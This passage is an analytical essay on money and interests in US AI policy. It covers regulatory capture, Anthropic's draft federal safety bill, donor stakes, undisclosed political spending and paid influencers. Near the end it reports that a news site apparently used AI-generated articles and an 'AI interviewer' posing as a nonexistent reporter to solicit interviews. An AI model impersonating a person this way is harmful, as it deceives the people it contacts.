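Suppose it costs a large AI developer $80 a year to serve each customer, and it costs a small rival $100. Competition from the rival holds the price at $100, so the large developer earns $20 per customer. A new rule then adds $5 per customer to the large developer's costs and $15 to the rival's, because the rival spreads its legal costs over fewer customers. The rival now has to charge $115. The large developer's costs are now $85, so it can charge just under $115 and earn almost $30 per customer.

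Now suppose the law exempts small developers. The rival still charges $100 and the large developer still pays its extra $5, so the large developer's profit falls to $15. The rule it had reason to lobby for now leaves it worse off. The accusation of capture therefore depends heavily on whom a law covers, which anyone can look up.

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a second mechanism, which he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Many American towns used to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also liked it because it closed their legal competitors for one day a week. The two groups didn't have to conspire or even meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, so nobody had to defend the bootleggers' profits in public.

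Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are AI executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and freely available models. Yandle's idea also fits Andreessen's own side, where a venture capital firm can use the concerns of small-company founders who sincerely worry about paperwork as cover for its own interests.

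Yandle's model is more useful for testing a company's motives than for insulting it, because it predicts when allies will disagree. Bootleggers and Baptists both want liquor shops closed on Sunday, but only the Baptists want the police to search for illegal alcohol. Similarly, a company that is using safety campaigners as cover should start to disagree with them when a bill would restrict the company itself.

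### The thresholds in California and New York

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. The law applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which cost roughly $100 million when the law passed. Developers with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the heaviest duties, but they must still publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents.

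The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that included adopting California's revenue threshold. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

Both laws therefore resemble the second version of the example, in which the large developer pays and the small one doesn't. Even a laboratory that had raised billions from investors could train a frontier model and avoid most of the duties if it had little to sell. Neither law requires a licence, so neither regulator has the power that the Civil Aeronautics Board used to keep newcomers out.

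AI rules could still give Anthropic an advantage over its large rivals. A company that already has a safety team and a published plan spends little to comply with a law that requires them, while a competitor without them has to catch up. But SB 53 offers little of this advantage. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the law would formalise practices that the leading companies already followed. The law's main effect on competition is to stop those companies from abandoning the practices later.

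The record on SB 1047, the stronger California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, suggests that Anthropic wanted rules it could comfortably live with rather than rules that would bury its rivals. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, objects that Anthropic opposed that bill and then endorsed a far weaker one. This is slightly unfair to the company. In July 2024 Anthropic said that it could not support SB 1047 as written, and asked for changes that included less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. A company trying to bury its rivals in regulation would be unlikely to ask for less enforcement.

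Anthropic's reply to the charge of regulatory capture relies on the same thresholds. When it announced its first gift, it said that good governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. The texts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act support that reply.

They don't support it for everything Anthropic wants. In both announcements, the company calls for tighter export controls on AI chips. In the July one, it also asks for action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. These measures would raise costs for Chinese developers, whose cheaper models compete with Anthropic's, and would cost Anthropic very little. Lowe Doescher's argument about oligopoly is much stronger here than for state safety laws. There is also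 a serious national security case for the controls, which many people who own no AI shares accept. But Anthropic's support adds little to that case, because the company would have reason to want the controls even if the case were weak.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the text was its own, and a spokesperson said it represented the Advanced AI Framework, proposals the company had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

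Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each laboratory and its models. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal court to block the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The bill would override some state laws.

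Safety advocates reacted badly and were described as "viscerally angry" in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and that it read like Anthropic's business interests "winning out". Hashim edits Transformer, which depends on philanthropic money. One of the critics he cited was Alex Bores, whom the Public First network had spent $13.2 million to support.

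Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the main objections in a post. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and disputes the post in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Cimino said that courts should be able to act quickly to block a model, but that so large a power needs protection against abuse. He compared it to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model could be permanent. He wants the government to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. He notes that the government had in practice already done this to one of Anthropic's own models, Fable 5, without any formal procedure. Anthropic had therefore experienced the power that its draft would put under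 a court's control, which gives it good reason to understand the risk of abuse and an obvious interest in making the power harder to use. According to Cimino, the draft would leave other national security powers and export controls in place, so it would not have removed every way to issue such an order.

Cimino defended the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion by saying that it came directly from California law. SB 53 does contain those numbers, but it uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for and report on, whereas the draft uses them to define what the government must prove to a court before it can stop a model. A high threshold does the public little harm in a law about planning and reporting, because a company can plan for a disaster that isn't imminent. It's a much greater obstacle when officials have to show that the disaster is imminent. Cimino conceded that it was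 "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

Preemption was the other main dispute. Since 2024, Anthropic has said that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and Cimino said that any override should be "scalpel-like". The draft would have let states keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and common-law liability. Mowshowitz objects that the standard on offer wasn't very strong. If he is right, the draft also fails to meet the condition that Anthropic published in February, when it gave money to a group that opposes preemption without stronger safeguards. Stanciuc reports that the company has since called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

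The arrangement for evaluators is closest to capture in the original sense. A ban on payments that depend on the results stops a laboratory from buying a particular verdict, but the laboratory can still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could likewise switch to another agency. Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator picked by the laboratory would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it.

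The draft does support a charge of self-interest, but a different one from Sacks's. He accused Anthropic of wanting heavy rules to crush small competitors, while Hashim and Mowshowitz accuse it of wanting light rules for itself. A company could want both, but the text would then have to burden newcomers, and the state laws Anthropic has backed do the opposite. The draft looks more like the work of an ordinary regulated company that accepts some oversight and would like to limit it.

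A more generous explanation is that Anthropic compromised to get a bill passed. Cimino said that some members of Congress won't pass any bill that doesn't also constrain regulation, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wants. A weak bill that becomes law may do more good than a strong one that fails. Mowshowitz answers that legislators learn from a company's first draft what it would settle for, and that later negotiation usually makes a bill weaker. The rewritten draft should be better evidence than either argument. If Anthropic lowers the burden of proof and no longer lets the laboratories choose the evaluator, the generous explanation becomes much more likely.

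### People whose job is to worry about AI

Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay that anyone who receives a salary or grants to promote panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too. He has a point. If the public and the funders stopped worrying about AI, many safety nonprofits would close and their staff would need other jobs.

But this interest differs from a company's in the bias it creates as well as in size. A nonprofit can't pay out profits, so its staff can gain a salary and a larger organisation, but not a fortune. People whose jobs depend on concern about AI have a reason to overstate the danger, and perhaps to be slow to admit that a problem is solved, but they have no financial reason to prefer a clause that lets laboratories choose their own evaluators. They are therefore less reliable on how likely a catastrophe is than on which of two bills is stricter.

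Public First Action, a nonprofit, needs concern about AI to continue and has a reason not to offend Anthropic, its largest known donor. Safety organisations that test models could also acquire a commercial interest, since a law requiring evaluations would bring them paying customers.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 1047. In 2024 he also owned part of Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems for safety, and critics said the bill would send it business. Hendrycks gave up his shares that July and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with theirs.

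## Which side has more money at stake?

The opponents of AI rules have far more money at stake than any safety organisation or anyone who works for one. But the supporters also include a company with a fortune to protect, Anthropic, which is now worth more than OpenAI. That fortune can give Anthropic a reason to want a rule or to fear it, depending on the rule.

### How to calculate a stake

A payer's stake in a rule is the value the payer holds, multiplied by the share of that value the rule would add or remove. Spending to influence the rule makes financial sense if the stake, multiplied by how much the spending changes the rule's chance of passing, exceeds the amount spent.

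Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a proposed rule would cut its value by 1%, costing its owners $10 billion. If they spend $125 million on a campaign against the rule, they break even if the campaign lowers the rule's chance of passing by 1.25 percentage points, and they profit if it lowers it by more. This is because 1.25% of $10 billion is $125 million.

Now suppose an investor who owns 5% of the company pays for the whole campaign. This investor has $500 million at stake, so the campaign has to lower the rule's chance of passing by 25 percentage points for the investor to break even. The other shareholders would get 95% of the benefit without paying anything.

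The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of politics on this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose the same rule would save the American public $20 billion by preventing fraud and accidents, twice what it would cost the company's owners. That is about $59 a person, and the public could match the company's $125 million campaign for 37 cents each. But one person's 37 cents makes no noticeable difference to the outcome, and people who give nothing receive the same $59. Most people therefore give nothing, and the company faces little organised opposition even though the public has more at stake.

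Olson concluded that small groups with concentrated interests organise easily, especially when one member stands to gain enough to justify paying for everybody. Large groups with diffuse interests usually have to give people another reason to join, such as the members-only insurance that some unions offer.

Olson's theory explains the opponents' money better than the supporters'. A few rich donors pay for much of the work on AI safety, and they would personally gain very little from most of the rules they favour. Olson doubted that his theory could explain much about charitable causes, where people give because they care what happens to others.

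### What the companies and their investors hold

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). By December 3 the share price had reached $122 and the valuation nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) reported almost the same share price that day but a valuation of only $1.57 trillion. The higher valuation assumes about 18 billion shares and the lower one about 13 billion. The larger share count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. It also matches the November valuation, so it is the better one for comparisons.

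OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, but its most recent funding valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). In May 2026, Greg Brockman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that his shares were worth nearly $30 billion.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a portion worth $112 billion at the November price. That implies a total holding of about $140 billion. If they keep the promise, they will still have an average of $4 billion each. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists early employees, Amazon and Google among the other winners.

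| Who holds the shares | Value | A 1% change |
|---|---|---|
| All Anthropic shareholders | $2.2 trillion | $22 billion |
| All OpenAI shareholders | $1.25 trillion | $12.5 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders, at the November price | $140 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Greg Brockman | about $30 billion | $300 million |

Andreessen Horowitz is harder to place in this table because it doesn't publish the value of its AI holdings. Campaign Legal Center names it as a major venture capital investor in AI, and it has backed OpenAI among many others. The firm raised $15 billion in new funds in January 2026 and manages more than $90 billion. If, for illustration, its AI holdings were worth $30 billion, a rule that cut their value by 1% would reduce it by $300 million. Most of that loss would fall on the pension funds, universities and others whose money the firm invests, because venture capitalists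 typically keep only about a fifth of the profits. The partners would lose about $60 million, slightly more than the $50 million that they and their firm gave to Leading the Future.

On those numbers, the gift would be a poor investment if all it did was stop one mild rule. It would make sense if the partners expected much harsher rules, or if the money could deter many rules at once, as Fairshake's did. The partners may also oppose AI rules for reasons that have little to do with profit.

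Part of Meta's stake is its capital spending, which came to about $72 billion in 2025 for data centres, servers and other projects. In January 2026 it forecast spending at least $115 billion that year. Only some of this money is at stake, because most of the buildings and chips would keep their value under most rules. But if a state law made even 1% of the 2026 spending worthless, Meta would lose more than $1 billion, far more than the $65 million in its two largest political committees.

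The $40 million that Anthropic has given to Public First Action is smaller still relative to the company's value. If a rule would raise that value by 1%, Anthropic would recover the money, on average, by increasing the rule's chance of passing by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The gift is therefore too small to count as a sacrifice, but this doesn't show that Anthropic gave it for profit, since the rule might instead lower the company's value.

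### What the safety organisations live on

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, spends about $7 million a year. Brockman's single gift to Leading the Future would cover MIRI's budget for more than three years.

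A budget covers one year, while a company's valuation includes profits that investors expect for decades, so it is fairer to compare a valuation with many years of budgets. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, which includes global health and animal welfare as well as AI. Ten years at that rate would come to $20 billion, still less than 1% of Anthropic's value.

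Salaries for senior technical researchers at these organisations can reach a few hundred thousand dollars. A 1% fall in the value of Brockman's shares would cost him as much as a researcher on $300,000 earns in 1,000 years. An average Anthropic founder would lose more than 600 years of that salary from a 1% fall in their shares, before subtracting anything they give away.

A salary also overstates how much money a person has at stake. A researcher whose nonprofit closed would lose only the difference in pay between that job and the next one. Many technical researchers could earn more at an AI company and get shares too, so some of them are already giving up money to stay where they are. Their colleagues who write policy papers or run campaigns have fewer well-paid alternatives, so they have more to lose.

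### The Anthropic shares behind the safety money

Critics say this comparison is misleading because much of the safety movement's money comes from Anthropic's success. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

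Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claimed in a September post that Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million early in 2025, and that the stock made up most of its portfolio. Bass argues that the safety organisations the foundation supports can't afford to let Anthropic fail. Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a related charge in the Washington Examiner, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

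Part of the claim is right. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman said they did this to avoid profiting personally from a sale, but he declined to name the nonprofit, so it may not be Good Ventures.

Bass's figure is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at close to $1 trillion by the time of Bass's post. A $500 million holding that grew at the same rate would have been worth about $8 billion by then. Anthropic's value has roughly doubled again since, so the holding would now be worth considerably more, though new shares may have diluted it.

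The foundation's tax filings don't show who owns the shares. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* gives figures up to June 2024, when the foundation had $7.94 billion in total assets. The transfer came several months later. The filing for the year to June 2025 could confirm or refute the claim, because private foundations have to list their investments and large donors. It was due in May 2026, with the usual extension. If the shares went to a different kind of nonprofit, the public may never learn which one.

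The older filings count against Bass's conclusion. Good Ventures spent $377 million in the year to June 2024, so at that pace its other assets could have paid for 21 years of grants even if the Anthropic shares became worthless. Grants have since grown to $2 billion a year at Coefficient, some of it from other donors, and at that rate the same assets would last about four years. If Anthropic failed, the organisations that Good Ventures supports would have to make painful cuts, but not all of them would close. Bass also writes of the evaluation group METR, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". That is inaccurate, because Anthropic can't cut off a grant from somebody else's foundation.

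The holding still matters, and the important question is which policies it gives the nonprofit a financial reason to support. If, for illustration, the holding were worth $10 billion and a rule written to suit Anthropic raised that value by 2%, the nonprofit would gain $200 million. Now suppose that governments adopted the regime that *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper (Barnett, 2026), analyses. They would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, restrict research that could get around the limit, and monitor the large data centres to enforce it. Companies could go on selling their existing models.

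That would not reassure a shareholder. Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth more than $3 trillion, while Campaign Legal Center puts the revenue of the entire American AI market at $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, more than $100 billion in 2026. Investors are therefore paying mostly for future growth, much of which depends on models that companies haven't trained yet. If the ban halved Anthropic's value, the nonprofit would lose $5 billion, 25 times what it would gain from the favourable rule.

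So the shares give their owner a reason to fund groups that want moderate rules, perhaps ones that suit Anthropic, and to avoid groups that want a halt. This is a real conflict of interest, but it discourages shareholders from funding the most alarming warnings, whereas critics accuse them of paying for alarm. Shareholders who fund a push for mild rules could still be seeking regulatory capture, but that motive can't easily explain money for a campaign to stop training larger models.

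Moskovitz told The New York Times that AI "is moving too fast" and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down. If governments took that advice, the nonprofit would probably lose billions of dollars on its shares. The filings also show that he and Tuna take no pay from Good Ventures. A statement to a newspaper is easy to make, though, so the grants are better evidence of his position. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists $4.03 million for the Center for AI Safety, which later co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Anthropic at first declined to support. But the grant predates the bill, so it is weak evidence of whether the couple wanted it to pass.

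More organisations will soon face the same conflict. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, although this depends on Anthropic and OpenAI both going public. Most of the money will go to causes other than AI safety, but even a small share would exceed what AI safety groups receive today. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies.

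Some people inside the movement are worried too. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, discusses what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it. Those employees may also be slow to sell their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that buyers struggled to find employees willing to sell, apparently because many employees thought the company was worth more than its valuation. Until they sell, how much they can give rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

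### What money leaves out

A person who owns no shares can still be badly biased about AI. After ten years of warning about catastrophe, someone would lose their reputation if the danger turned out to be small, and an investor who had spent those years promising abundance would be just as embarrassed by a disaster. Both have friends who share their views and an audience that expects to hear them repeated, and changing sides could hurt either of them more than losing a year's salary.

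Ideology can be a stronger motive than either money or reputation. Marc Andreessen has argued in print for years that technology improves human life and that governments mostly get in its way. He might well pay to oppose AI rules even if he no longer owned any AI companies. Many supporters of AI rules distrust large corporations in general and would probably distrust AI companies whatever the evidence on safety.

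Fear for one's own life can also outweigh a salary. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules. By that measure, a rule is worth $130,000 to someone who believes it would cut their chance of dying by one percentage point. If a rule cut every American's risk by one in 10,000, it would be worth $1,300 to each person and about $440 billion in total, or 20 times the effect of a 1% change in Anthropic's value. The two sides disagree about whether any rule would do this. But if the fears are even slightly justified, the public has the largest stake, and Olson's theory predicts that it will be the hardest group to organise.

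Opponents of AI rules can have the same kind of stake. A patient with an incurable disease who expects AI to find a treatment has good reason to fear delay.

Fear and share ownership distort judgement in different ways. A shareholder profits when buyers and legislators believe that AI is safe, whether or not it is. If AI is safe, a frightened person is better off learning that, because neither the fear nor the rules are needed. Frightened people can still be wrong and may ignore good news, but they don't gain from misleading anyone.

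### How the answer changes with the rule

The direction of each stake is easier to see one rule at a time:

| Rule | American frontier developers, including Anthropic | Safety organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Small cost | Almost no change |
| Mandatory outside evaluation | Larger cost, smallest for companies that already allow it | New work for groups that test models |
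| Tighter export controls on AI chips | Probable gain, from weaker Chinese competition | Almost no change |
| Ban on training above a computing limit | Very large loss | Loss of gifts that depend on AI shares |

A frontier company has more money at stake than a safety organisation in any rule that would noticeably change the company's value. Even if investors have overvalued Anthropic tenfold, a 1% change in its value would exceed everything Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026. A strict ban on training would clearly hurt Anthropic as well as Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, so the AI companies' owners share a financial interest in avoiding one, whichever political group they fund.

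Whether an AI company would gain or lose money from a rule requiring outside evaluation depends on the details. A company that already pays for extensive testing might gain more from its rivals' new costs than it loses to its own, or it might lose overall because the rule delays its next model. Shareholders seem to expect a loss from regulation in general. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) lists regulation among investors' worries about Anthropic and notes that fears of more scrutiny, particularly of data centre construction, rose after the Democrats' gains in the midterms.

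Anthropic's share price is now a rough way to check. If its shares rise relative to other technology shares on a day when Congress unexpectedly advances a strict bill, investors probably think the bill would help the company. The test will work only for rules with large effects, because the price moves a lot for other reasons. The shares gained 47% in their first two weeks, while a rule worth $22 billion to Anthropic would move them by 1%.

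## Which side's interests are harder to see?

On the evidence so far, supporters of AI rules hide more of their donors, while opponents hide more about whom they pay and who speaks for them. But an organisation that favours AI rules uncovered most of the known examples of opponents doing this, and critics of the supporters have mostly looked at donors.

Suppose a mother says in an Instagram video that America needs a single national standard for AI. Viewers may not know who funded the video, which companies received the money, or whether she is speaking for herself or for a client. A group can hide any one of these facts without hiding the others.

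The evidence varies too. Some cases are admitted by the group involved, others are documented in public records or in reporting that other people can check, and the rest are alleged, meaning that someone has inferred them but the group hasn't confirmed them.

### Who gave

The main nonprofit on each side is a 501(c)(4), so neither has to name its donors. Public First Action probably has more undisclosed money, since the public can't identify most of the donors behind about $60 million of what it said it had raised by the end of June. It also runs the $15 million campaign aimed at conservatives that Baeza Garcia reported, so Republicans who see the ads can't look up who paid for them.

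The equivalent sum at Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, may be closer to $20 million, the part of the network's claimed cash that its federal committees didn't report. Both estimates rely on the groups' own statements. The largest known donors to both networks gave openly.

Innovation Council Action, the group close to the White House, names no donors. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a Utah company filing that lists the group's three directors. Mark Woolway is the president of Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm that David Sacks founded, and Brian Murray is its chief operating officer. Chris Applegate appears to be a political fundraiser who oversees Vice President JD Vance's relations with donors. The filing shows who helps control the group, but it isn't evidence that Sacks or his firm gave it money.

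Sometimes donors' names are just disclosed late. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that a new super PAC in the network, Building the Future, had spent $400,000 on a South Carolina race before it had reported any donations. The money must have come in after the September 30 cut-off for its latest report.

One reasonable defence of donor secrecy is that it protects people from retaliation. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list, because members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced violence. An engineer at an AI company who pays for a campaign that her employer opposes could reasonably fear for her career, and an investor who funds the other side could face a boycott. But this argument is much weaker for someone who gives $5 million than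 for someone who gives $500, because the larger donor has less to fear and can buy far more influence.

### Journalists and evaluators

Critics of the supporters mostly complain that AI money funds people who look independent. In November 2025 Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for American fears about AI, by which he largely meant money from effective altruists, according to Fortune (2025). He cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap can't show what effect the money had, because the two countries also differ in politics, press and recent economic growth.

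The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a better example for the critics. It pays for fellowships that place reporters in newsrooms such as Time and NBC News. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested early in Anthropic. Someone could therefore read a story about the dangers of AI without realising that donors with a link to Anthropic had helped pay the reporter.

Tarbell discloses all this. It names its main funders and says that they have no control over what its fellows write. Newsrooms can also mention the fellowship in a reporter's biography, as NBC News has done. But a reader would have to trace the connection from the biography to Tarbell, then to Coefficient Giving, then to Anthropic, and few will. The disclosures protect Tarbell from a charge of secrecy, but they do little to inform most of its fellows' readers.

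METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. In 2024 it announced a large grant from the Audacious Project, which pools money from several philanthropists. Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants, so anyone can look up what it gave to policy groups such as the Horizon Institute.

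Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes these organisations as parts of a self-reinforcing system. In its account, AI companies commission evaluations, the evaluators report alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise journalists to cover them, and public fear strengthens the case for giving evaluators more power. Crozier makes a similar charge. The incentives the article describes are real. But much of it is about the evaluators' politics and associations, including the METR chief executive's support for open borders, and the organisations themselves have published most of the connections it draws.

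The main gap in the public record is the name of the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares. The decision to withhold it has been acknowledged.

The stronger charge, that safety organisations speak for Anthropic, is hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The center, which has received money from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, signed the statement in November, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The statement accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. A front group would be unlikely to make that accusation just before a share sale. The statement is weaker evidence about organisations that didn't sign it.

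### Who received the money

A super PAC must list everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint with the FEC that accused Leading the Future's two election committees of evading this rule. Between December and April, each had paid nearly all its money to a single company:

| Committee | Company | Amount | Share of the committee's spending |
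|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | $6,499,447 | 96.8% |
| American Mission | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | $4,152,882 | 95.1% |

The complaint's figure of 94.4% for American Mission matches only the $4,123,003 that Summit Ridge received for election advertising, and leaves out another $29,879 for websites and other overheads. The complaint also counts Andreessen Horowitz's gifts twice. Neither slip weakens its main argument, which is about what kind of companies these are.

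Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no clients outside the Leading the Future network. Yet according to the committees' reports, the two companies provided polling, research, television advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. That range of work normally takes several specialist firms.

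All of that is documented. Campaign Legal Center alleges, based on inference, that the companies are shells that pass the money on to the contractors who do the work.

If the inference is right, the committees may still have a legal defence. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it didn't have to list its media firm's subcontractors, because the firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions.

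The names of contractors can matter to voters. In 1996 Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, hired a phone-bank company with ties to the white supremacist David Duke. He routed the payments through his media firm and later admitted doing so to keep the company's name out of his reports. Contractors' names can also show whether the people who run a political group are steering its donors' money to their own businesses. Zac Moffatt of Leading the Future has past ties to one such business, the consulting firm Targeted Victory, but the complaint doesn't identify the final recipients, so it offers no evidence that the firm is one of them.

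In a separate case, Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* describes how Targeted Victory set up a nonprofit, American Resolve, that sends most of its money back to the firm. The article centres on Nathan Leamer, who now runs Build American AI.

The two super PACs could have innocent reasons for using Lantern and Summit Ridge. Campaigns often hire one firm to manage many suppliers, and some suppliers don't want their other clients to know they work for an unpopular cause. The super PACs can reply to the FEC before it votes, but the law keeps such cases confidential until the commission closes them, and this one appears to be still open. An investigation would need four votes on the six-seat commission. Three commissioners voted in 2022 to dismiss a similar complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, and Campaign Legal Center was still fighting that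 dismissal in court when it filed this complaint.

No comparable case involving the Public First network has come to light. But much of its spending, and some of Leading the Future's, goes through nonprofits. A nonprofit's annual tax return lists only its five highest-paid contractors, often more than a year after it paid them, so both sides can keep most contractors' names private without using a shell company.

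### Who is speaking

Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired in May 2026 that Build American AI was paying influencers on TikTok and Instagram to promote American AI. The campaign encouraged them to describe China's progress as a danger to American jobs, privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Tech Oversight Project (2026), which condemned the campaign, adds that the campaign's vendors sought out "left-of-center" influencers with family and lifestyle audiences, and that the advertisements did not disclose their funding.

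The campaign Wired documented was probably legal, because election law doesn't require influencers to reveal that a political group has paid them. Lorenz had reported in 2025 on a similar programme that paid Democratic influencers.

A larger operation on the right became public in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI. Its author, Philip Dowdell, found that their links passed through a tracking address owned by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for each click or sign-up. He counted at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most posts carried no disclosure, but one labeled as an advertisement mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action.

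The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend paid the influencers, but weaker evidence of who paid Urban Legend, which declined to comment. The campaigns also served several interests. Many attacked OpenAI as well as Anthropic for being "woke", and Brockman would have had little reason to fund those attacks. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety line, so someone who supports AI rules may have used the same hidden channel.

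In June 2026 Lorenz and The Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies, exposed anonymous accounts linked to Build American AI. One of them, @JonathanDoomer, posed as an opponent of AI while praising China and posting memes that encouraged violence. Politico later described the account as a straw man for the arguments Leading the Future thought its opponents were making. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

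That reply partly concedes the case, since it doesn't deny a connection, but it leaves open who approved the posts and whether the network's money paid for them. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* treats both questions as settled. This case is the most serious on either side, because a fake opponent misleads people about what a whole movement believes, while an influencer who hides a payment misleads them only about their own motives.

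**The Wire by Acutus**, a news site, came to light because of an email. In it, a reporter named Michael Chen requested a written-only interview with Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI rules. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, the director of The Midas Project, who could find no such reporter.

For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. It classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human work. The site's public code included a button for generating a draft and settings for an "AI interviewer". According to the site's records, the median time to resolve all the problems that the automated review found in an article was 44 seconds. At least one expert, a Harvard professor, answered questions that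 probably came from the software.

So the automation is documented, but the link to Leading the Future is only alleged. It depends on a chain of associations:

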